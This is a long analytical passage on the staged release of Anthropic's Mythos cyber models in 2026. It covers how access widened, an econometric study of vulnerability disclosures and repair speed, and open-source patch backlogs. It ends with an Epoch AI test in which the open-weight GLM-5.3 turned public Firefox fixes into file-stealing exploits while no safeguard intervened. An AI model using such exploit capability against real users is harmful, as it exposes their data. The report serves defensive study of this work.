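The start of the window is uncertain by a few weeks. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks". If that means three weeks, restricted use began on about 17 March. For organisations that joined in the June expansion, the window opened on 2 June at the earliest, and later if they took time to meet the security requirements.

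The table shows the number of days from each start to each possible end, assuming that Moonshot kept to its planned date of 27 July and that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights exactly two weeks after announcing the model.

| End point | From first partner use (about 17 March) | From the announcement (7 April) | From the expansion (2 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on general release (by 30 April) | 44 | 23 | Already past |
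| GLM-5.2 weights (16 June) | 91 | 70 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 weights (27 July) | 132 | 111 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 announced (14 August) | 150 | 129 | 73 |
| GLM-5.3 weights (about 28 August) | 164 | 143 | 87 |

The best single estimate is 164 days, or a little over five months, because it runs from the first restricted use to the first plausibly comparable open-weight model. The GPT-5.5 row measures only how long Anthropic alone had the capability. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were too weak at exploitation to end the period, although they did make simpler attacks cheaper.

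The last column matters most for hospitals and water companies. If they repaired flaws at the worked model's rate (r = 0.10), an 87-day window would reduce harm from the flaws in their software by 25%, compared with 42% for a partner that started in March. If each fix also took two months to reach users, the figures would fall to 8% and 29%. Hospitals and water companies would then get less than a third of the partner's benefit, although their window was about half as long.

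### How access widened

Anthropic moved from vetted access to general sale sooner than it had suggested. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough.

The two statements are easier to reconcile given what Anthropic wanted from the safeguards. In early June it was looking for safeguards that would stop attackers without getting in the way of legitimate work. The ones it released were strong, but Anthropic described them as stricter than ideal and acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It had apparently decided that it could release the model before making the safeguards more precise.

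Existing Mythos Preview users could upgrade to Mythos 5 for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than the Preview's price. The US directive of 12 June briefly interrupted access to both new models. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. By then, vetted access was a standing service that security teams could apply for without an invitation.

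OpenAI relied on applications for access earlier. According to CyberScoop, in April it released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4 Cyber, to users who passed identity checks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, describes a wider programme combining its models with tools for finding and patching flaws. About 30 security companies could build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, so their customers could benefit without direct access. In May, OpenAI had also arranged access with six countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea) and with EU institutions such as the bloc's cybersecurity agency.

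The same announcement changed what OpenAI was restricting. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, but the full version was also more capable. It turned 39.5% of the known flaws in ExploitGym into working exploits, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) followed on 10 August, four days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It divides access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen ordinary users' requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and build exploits. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time with the filters and 2% without them, so nearly all of the restriction on these requests comes from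 refusals trained into the model.

Both individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. They must verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

### Who was left out

All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in April are American. The first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare, although attacks on these sectors can endanger lives. It did not include OpenAI, which Willison regretted because OpenAI's models were already good at finding flaws. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

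It is hard to say exactly who still lacked access after June. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic named neither the new partners nor their countries. There may be good security reasons for this, since naming the organisations with access would identify targets for anyone hoping to steal it. But without the names, outsiders cannot check whether a particular country's hospitals or power companies had any early protection.

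About 200 organisations had access in June, at most 0.2% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimated would eventually need the most advanced tools. This percentage understates the programme's reach, because one fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. It is a fairer measure for software that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's own booking system, because outside partners would have had no reason to examine it.

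Choosing large software companies first probably got more flaws fixed per month, because these companies have security teams and can send updates to millions of machines. But it gave the least time to organisations that tend to fix flaws slowly. Anthropic could have eased this tradeoff by admitting the second group in April, but it would have had to check four times as many organisations before letting any of them use a model it considered dangerous.

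## A natural experiment on what firms with early access disclosed and fixed

Anthropic gave only its chosen partners in the software industry early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, uses this difference in access to estimate the effects on which flaws firms disclosed, how fast they fixed them, and how attackers and outside researchers responded.

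Mosk estimates the effect of access to Mythos Preview with a method called difference-in-differences. Mosk measures how much disclosures changed after April 2026 at firms with access and at firms without it, and attributes to access only the part of the first group's change that goes beyond the second group's. The second group is needed because other AI tools were improving at the same time, which could also have changed the number of disclosures. Mosk compares changes rather than totals because some firms disclose more flaws than others in any year, as Microsoft does compared with a small router maker.

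### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, firms with access go from 20 disclosed flaws a month to 60, while firms without it go from 4 to 6. The second group's disclosures grew by half, so without the model, the first group's would be expected to grow by half too, to 30. They reached 60, so the estimate is that access doubled them.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without access, the first group would have changed in the same way as the second. Nobody can observe whether it would have, and "in the same way" can mean different things. If both groups would have added the same number of flaws, the first would have reached only 22, and the estimated effect would be 38 extra flaws instead of 30. Renson and Westreich (2025) point out in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* that trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't on another, and that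 there is typically no logical reason to prefer either scale.

Mosk assumes equal percentage growth. That seems the better choice here, because the firms with access averaged 29 disclosures a month before the launch, while even the larger Chinese firms averaged about five.

### The firms and the data

The 13 firms with access are Anthropic, IBM and the eleven partners Anthropic named in April, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. IBM joined Project Glasswing on 19 May, so Mosk counts its access from May and the other firms' access from April.

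The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo, ZTE, Xiaomi, Tencent and Alibaba. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models, so none of these firms could have had early access. Huawei, the PDF-software company Foxit, and the router makers Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Anthropic also bars Russian firms such as Yandex and Kaspersky, but few Russian companies publish flaws in the international system, and including nine of them in the comparison adds only ten flaws.

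A second comparison group has 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not named partners at the launch. They include Oracle, Adobe, Intel, Qualcomm, SAP and five banks. These firms resemble the partners more closely, but some may have gained access in the June expansion, so Mosk ends this comparison in May 2026. The cutoff matters for firms such as Oracle, which disclosed 67 flaws a month in April and May, then 719 a month from June to September.

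A publicly disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE identifier, a number in a shared international list. Mosk combined that list with China's national database to get 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. Two catalogues, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security company VulnCheck, supply the date of the first known attack on each flaw.

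### What the firms disclosed

The average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month before it had access and 116 afterwards, a fourfold increase. The Chinese firms together disclosed 157 a month before and 193 afterwards, about a fifth more. Mosk's main estimate gives every firm equal weight, so Microsoft and Google do not dominate it. By that estimate, access raised disclosures by about 120% (95% confidence interval 46% to 228%), or 36 more flaws per firm each month.

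The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which score above the median for potential damage, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Disclosures of subtler mistakes, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those of memory errors, which AI tools find most easily because a crash confirms them automatically.

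A firm could also have produced a jump in disclosures by publishing old reports it had held back. Many of the new disclosures would then have had identifiers reserved long before. Mosk found no increase in flaws that had waited more than 90 days between reservation and publication, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. The shorter wait doesn't prove that firms worked faster, since some may reserve an identifier only once a fix is ready, but it does suggest that most of the flaws were newly found.

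### Whether repairs slowed down

Mosk found no evidence that Glasswing firms took longer to fix each flaw after April, although they had many more to fix. The analysis used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies and publishes each one after the company ships a fix. Before April, a Glasswing firm typically took about 110 days to fix one of these flaws. Afterwards, that time fell by an estimated 28% relative to other companies. The estimate is imprecise, but Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

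The Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which package other developers' software for users, also continued to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws after a median of one day.

Other measures are much less informative. The share of Zero Day Initiative reports that Glasswing firms fixed within 90 days rose by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of 42 points either way. Mosk detected no slowdown in how quickly firms fixed reported flaws, but an estimate this imprecise can't rule one out. The data also cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, not those still waiting for a fix.

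That queue could be long. Mosk's estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that pace, it would take 21 months to publish the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in about the first month. The comparison is loose because about 50 organisations contributed to the 10,000, but it supports Mosk's suspicion that firms were finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

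The results also provide little evidence about volunteer-run software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the ledger covers reports to open-source projects and leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

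### A smaller share exploited, but no fewer attacks

In the six months before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The decline was mainly in zero-days, which Mosk counts as flaws already under attack when they became public. The share of flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

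The number of exploited flaws did not detectably change after the launch. Both before and after it, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers had already exploited or went on to exploit within three months. Before the launch, that was 1.7% of roughly 380 monthly disclosures. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to about 630, the same 6.5 flaws are only 1.0% of the total. This 40% fall in the share could easily be mistaken for a fall in attacks, even though attackers exploited just as many flaws.

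Mosk calls this dilution, and it happens almost automatically. A flaw that a firm finds by scanning its code has usually not been attacked yet, whereas many zero-days become public because someone noticed an attack in progress. As a firm finds more flaws by scanning, zero-days therefore make up a smaller share of its disclosures, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

If early access had pre-empted attacks, the number of zero-days should also have fallen, because defenders would have removed flaws that attackers were about to use. Mosk found no clear fall, but six months may be too soon to see one. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably developed many of the summer's zero-days before April.

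The opposite worry is that more disclosures show attackers more flaws to exploit. EPSS, an automated forecasting system, rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds. Mosk found no matching rise in actual attacks, but attacks are so rare that the estimates are rough. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by an estimated 34%, with an interval from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. For flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, which bear most directly on this worry, the interval runs from a 78% fall to almost a tripling.

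Even the fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk describes it as suggestive. It is statistically significant after one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and after three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The Chinese comparison also rests on very few cases, because in the main study period attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to come to light, with a median of 175 days after disclosure.

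### Where outside researchers went

Large software companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, usually through "bug bounty" programmes. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview, but the Glasswing firms whose code they searched now had it and could find the same flaws first. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and compared those who had concentrated on Glasswing firms' code with those who had worked elsewhere.

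After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than would otherwise be expected, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Their chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change, so they seem to have shifted to other companies' code rather than quit. Some of the benefit of early access may therefore have reached companies outside the programme, because skilled people had more time to search those companies' code.

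The effect was small in absolute terms. It amounts to about one fewer flaw reported every two years by each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code. Together, that is roughly 40 fewer reports a month, less than a tenth of the 470 extra disclosures that Mosk attributes to early access.

The 57% estimate also has a wide margin of error, from 7% to 80%. The researchers who specialised in Glasswing firms' code were already reporting fewer flaws there during 2025, so part of the later decline may be a continuation of that trend. But overall, external reports to the average Glasswing firm tripled, from 18 a month to 54, mostly because of submissions from people who had received no credit in 2024.

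### Tests of the comparison

Renson and Westreich reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases such as a lottery, where it is uncontroversial that the people who receive a treatment would have fared like everyone else without it. They would not use the term here, because Anthropic deliberately chose very large firms with important software and strong security teams, and these firms might have increased their searches in 2026 anyway. Mosk acknowledges that selection was not random and tries to rule out other explanations by changing the comparison. The table shows the main alternative comparisons, with each estimate converted to a percentage.

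| Version of the comparison | Estimated change in disclosures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, against Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Glasswing firms allowed their own long-term trend | +99% | +32% to +199% |
| Based on raw counts, so large firms weigh more | +211% | +75% to +454% |
| Effect of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 separated out | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
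| Imaginary launch one year earlier | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The imaginary launch tests the method, which would be untrustworthy if it found an effect where nothing had happened. Leaving out any single firm also changes the estimate little. It stays between 100% and 139%, and is lowest without Google. Using only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms gives an estimate of about 90%.

Most firms in the Chinese group disclose nothing in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so Mosk adds one to every count before taking logs. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that estimates made this way depend on the units of measurement and are not true percentage changes. The estimate based on raw counts avoids this problem and shows a larger effect, so the zeros do not explain the increase, although they make the 120% figure less exact than it looks.

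Another concern is that only 13 firms were treated. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) warns that standard margins of error can be badly wrong in such cases, however many comparison firms there are. Mosk therefore estimated the effect for each Glasswing firm separately and tested whether the average of the 13 results could be zero. An average that far from zero would occur by chance 0.2% of the time. Mosk also tried twelve methods for the main estimate, and eleven gave intervals that exclude zero.

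The most serious challenge to the headline figure is the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, which shows a rise of only 40%, with an interval that just includes zero. Some of those 26 firms may have been among the 40-odd unnamed organisations that also received Mythos Preview in April, which would make the estimate too low. But the period measured probably matters more than the choice of comparison firms. Compared with Chinese firms, the increase was also modest in the first two months, at about 27% and 68%, and grew later. The claim that disclosures more than doubled therefore relies heavily on data from June to September, when other capable models were on sale and OpenAI had begun its own programme for defenders.

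Part of the rise came from access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and which Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk separates the two models' effects, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to 63%. This may be slightly too low, because the calculation attributes March to Opus, although many partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

The effects of money and attention are harder to separate from the effect of the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a budget like Project Glasswing's. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI separately counted about 2,500 serious disclosures from 21 major organisations in July, five times the record before Mythos Preview.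 This count confirms the surge in disclosures but doesn't establish its cause, because the 21 organisations include companies outside the original partnership.

Chinese disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the company concerned. If China had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the effect of access look larger than it was. But Chinese companies published more flaws in their own products after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46. The number of independent researchers credited on Chinese products also rose, from 50 a month to 57.

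Mosk cannot rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached any public database. In addition, VulDB, an independent organisation that assigns many identifiers for Chinese products, assigned far fewer from May to July. It issued 18 in July, compared with 172 in April. This unexplained dip probably inflates the estimated effect for those months, although VulDB's numbers recovered in August.

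### The gap between countries

Before the launch, Chinese companies already disclosed fewer flaws and did so under different rules. Anthropic's restriction meant that the tools they could use to find flaws also differed. Mosk concludes that firms with access roughly doubled the hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded firms. Mosk also compares the restriction to an export control, although a private company imposed it.

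The gap may also endanger people outside China. The flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals link into large networks of infected devices. Project Glasswing does not protect a router owner in another country if the manufacturer could not join, and criminals may use these networks to attack anyone.

How long this gap lasts depends on how soon Chinese firms get comparable models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have them within just under a year, if it doesn't already. In August, GLM-5.3 gave Chinese companies a much better tool for finding flaws, but Mosk's main data end in September, too early to show whether those companies' disclosures caught up.

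### What the results imply about a window

Mosk provides good evidence that large software companies fixed flaws during the window, and that they began fixing them faster within weeks of getting access. This counts against the view that a few months is too short for anybody to use.

The study cannot show how much later harm those repairs prevented, because nobody knows how many flaws remained. After the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 1,500 flaws a month. If Mythos Preview could have found 15,000 flaws in their software, that pace would match the worked model's quick repair rate (r = 0.10), and a five-month window would cut later harm by 39%. If it could have found 150,000, the rate would be 0.01 and the same window would cut later harm by only 5%.

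Mosk also does not observe whether customers installed the fixes. Delay in installing them is risky because attackers often act immediately. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, reported that 88% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 48 hours of disclosure.

The study also does not test whether the firms needed exclusive access. It compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not. Under an immediate public release, the Glasswing firms would still have had the model, but so would attackers. The firms might have searched for flaws just as hard, or harder under the pressure of attacks. The restriction gave them time to publish fixes before attackers could use the same model, and the value of that time depends on attacks that Mosk could not yet observe.

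The count of exploited flaws covers disclosures up to the end of May and follows each for three months, so it describes attacks while the window was open and ends in late August, almost exactly when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The comparison with Chinese firms runs about a month longer, but it follows only flaws that firms had disclosed by August. If attackers used GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the companies had missed, or had found but not yet fixed, the data would exclude most of those attacks.

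## How many of the reported flaws were repaired

The data on open-source software are more complete than Mosk's because they include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source code, how many it has reported to the maintainers, and how many of those they have patched. By 2 November 2026, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws.

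### What the totals count

Published totals for Glasswing run from 217 to 129,000, mostly because they count different things.

The earliest total, more than 10,000 serious flaws announced by June, came from the first partners' scans of their own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a much larger figure that Anthropic gave in October, at least 129,000 verified flaws of any severity between April and July, based on a survey of only some partners. Anthropic's own open-source scans had added another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. None of these totals comes with a count of repairs.

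The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings shows 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before any of them were checked.

| Open-source findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
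| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check. The last row comes from a separate ledger, which has 7,349 entries for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, and Anthropic adds the details later.

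### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project since April. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger in September. By November the ledger showed 217, only 15 more, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates in those two months.

VulnCheck's own tally of published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic had reached 442 in November, about 0.5% of all CVEs published this year. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It is weak evidence, because a flaw that maintainers fix before attackers learn of it should not be exploited, and attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws.

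The figure of 15 fixes is misleading too. Over the same period, the number of patched flaws on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity noticed in September that the dashboard and the ledger disagreed, and suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not reviewed it enough. A delay in labelling is a more likely explanation. Anthropic names the affected project only when a flaw's disclosure window closes, and Garrity could sort all 202 fixed flaws by project. Anthropic therefore seems to label a flaw "fixed" in the ledger only after the window closes, which can be long after the patch. The ledger lagged from the start. VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws there in June, although Anthropic had already counted 97 patches on 22 May. Cornelißen, who compared VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard, also concluded that part of the criticism misreads the numbers.

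Even 629 is probably too low. Anthropic said in a May report, quoted by SecurityWeek, that some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so it has to find those patches by scanning the code. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs is also nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard, though some of VulnCheck's may come from work outside the open-source programme.

The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from two to more than 1,600. This also troubled Garrity, who attributed it to other people finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. Garrity has better evidence of slow reporting, which is that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

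The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer will not fix, so it doesn't measure how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. The security firms gave the same severity rating as Claude 88% of the time, but maintainers tended to give lower ratings. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

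Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since VulnCheck competes for the attention of security buyers and Anthropic keeps the records of its own programme. The hashes stop Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding, but outsiders cannot inspect the findings it has yet to reveal. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic about the criticism for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* but had received no reply by publication on 11 November.

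### What curl rejected

VulnCheck's most quoted example is curl, the data-transfer tool. Its maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

They have since judged all 45 reports in the batch. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* lists five confirmed vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs. The other four reports were wrong. Three described no bug, and one suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but only 11% of the 45 identified a vulnerability, a lower share than in the other reports curl received this year. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it had not exaggerated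 much.

The batch still took a lot of work. The maintainers worked through the reports over several days, found them far too long, and had not yet fixed 11 of the bugs when Stenberg wrote. They also had another 23 ordinary bugs from the same email to look at. Stenberg thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if future findings are as trivial. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may have worse flaws, but they may also have fewer people to deal with them.

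### Verification and the opt-in scanner

Anthropic says checking findings by hand limits how fast it can report them. It pays six outside firms to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By 26 August they had reviewed 5,008 candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November they had reviewed 1,368 more, or about 600 a month, while new candidates arrived almost nine times as fast. At that rate of review, the firms would need more than four years to clear the existing queue, even if Claude found nothing else.

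Anthropic responded in part by skipping the check and sending unreviewed findings in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. On 8 October it turned this into a service. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the service as free, periodic scans by the company's strongest models. Maintainers enrol by submitting a request through the scanner's code repository and get reports as soon as a scan finishes.

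This removes Anthropic's queue by asking maintainers to do the checking, as the curl team found. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have too many reports. The service is for established, widely used projects that can keep up with verified serious flaws and want to look further. It may speed up repair in those projects but offers little to projects with the largest backlogs.

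### Maintainers' time

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports and patched 12%, so most of the unpatched flaws had been acknowledged. Some of the shortfall is due to timing. The number of reported flaws more than doubled between late August and early November, so over half of the reports were less than ten weeks old, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes details.

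But Anthropic had also conceded in May that its reports were creating "a genuine problem" by adding to the load on already overworked people. The Atlantic Council notes that the rate of security reports to curl had doubled within a year.

Automated patches save some of this work. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes, and Anthropic's scanner often includes a suggested patch. For curl, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Someone also has to review every patch, because AI-written patches can introduce new security flaws.

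More money could pay for more repair work. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Split equally among the 680 projects with reported flaws, that would be about $51,000 each, less than a year's pay for most security engineers. The number of patches per month did not rise in the ten weeks after the announcement, though that is very little time to hire anyone.

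### Release and installation

A maintainer who has written a patch still has to test and release it. Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to do this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a planned 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can now find the same flaws with an open-weight model, but it could also lead Anthropic to publish details of flaws that an understaffed project has not fixed.

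Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the fix is released, and warns that users may not have installed it. A programmer writing at jyn.dev argues that installation is now the hardest part. Updating critical systems often requires physical access or a staged rollout to avoid an interruption. A patch to the Linux kernel doesn't protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. The programmer wants governments to pay for this work, especially in hospitals and local government, and to set deadlines for it. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the fixes, but most of what it has announced since concerns the earlier stages.

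### Why large firms repaired faster

This record does not necessarily contradict Mosk's finding that large firms fixed flaws at least as fast as before, because the two data sets hardly overlap. Mosk measured companies' repairs to their own products, which Anthropic's ledger leaves out. The ledger presumably also leaves out the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic says it has fixed in its own systems.

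Having paid staff does not fully explain the difference. Many of the open-source projects depend on volunteers, but Cisco maintains the virus scanner ClamAV, and Amazon maintains Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. Both have published CVEs on the dashboard. The encryption library wolfSSL, maintained by a company of the same name, has 13 of the 95 CVEs listed there. The remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice have 12 each, so almost 40% of the list comes from three of the 680 projects, all of which could handle many reports at once.

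Firms that scan their own code also choose when to scan, how much to look for and who will fix the flaws they find. But outside maintainers get reports when Anthropic sends them.

Both findings could also be true of the same organisation, since a company could fix each flaw it works on within three months and still have thousands it has not started on. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious disclosures from notable organisations in June, and Epoch AI counted about 2,500 in July. Together these are far fewer than the 33,000 serious flaws that Anthropic attributes mainly to its partners. Many of those 33,000 may be in internal or online systems, which a company can fix without publishing anything.

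### A monthly repair rate

The dashboard's history is enough for a rough estimate of r, the repair rate in the worked model. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The number of reports in August comes from Garrity's count of the ledger.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
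| 26 August | about 2,300 | 421 | about 1,900 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 103 flaws a month until August and 93 a month afterwards. The monthly repair rate, measured as a share of the average number waiting, fell from about 0.06 to 0.03, mainly because the queue grew. The fall partly reflects new reports that maintainers had barely started on, but it also suggests that they can fix roughly 100 of these flaws a month however many Anthropic sends.

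Those rates leave out the flaws that Anthropic has found but not reported, which an attacker with a comparable model could also find. If half of the 37,966 candidates are real and distinct, 100 patches a month is a rate of only 0.005. For large firms, Mosk's estimates imply a typical repair time of about 80 days, or a rate of 0.26. The rate of 0.26 is an upper limit because it excludes flaws that firms have not fixed.

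| Flaws included | Monthly repair rate | Reduction in harm from a five-month window | Time to repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms, completed repairs only | 0.26 | 73% | Under 3 months |
| Reported open-source flaws, May to August | 0.06 | 26% | 12 months |
| Reported open-source flaws, August to November | 0.03 | 14% | 23 months |
| All open-source candidates, if half are real | 0.005 | 2% | Over 11 years |

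The reductions are calculated as if users install each patch at once, so the true reductions are smaller. On this evidence, five months was long enough for a well-staffed company to repair much of what it chose to work on. Open-source maintainers would have needed one to two years to repair half of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and no plausible restriction would have lasted long enough for them to repair half of the flaws Anthropic found.

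The worked model also treats all flaws as equally harmful. If maintainers fix the most dangerous ones first, this makes the open-source record look worse than it is. Anthropic's count in May offers some evidence that they do. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, compared with 22 of the other 1,066. At about 100 patches a month, they could repair roughly 500 flaws in a five-month window, so the order in which they receive the reports may matter more than how many flaws the model finds.

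## Laboratory tests of the open-weight models that caught up

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a fifth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Several organisations have since tested what anyone can do with the model. The most informative test used flaws that developers had already fixed.

### Six versions of Firefox

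Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before users receive it in a new version. Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* that the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

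*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the set-up. For each browser version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and all the information public by the release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the main release, and gave no further help. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could steal saved passwords the same way.

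GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's.

The $1,000 figure excludes most of the project's cost. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. But someone who already had a working set-up could attack a new version every week for about $52,000 a year.

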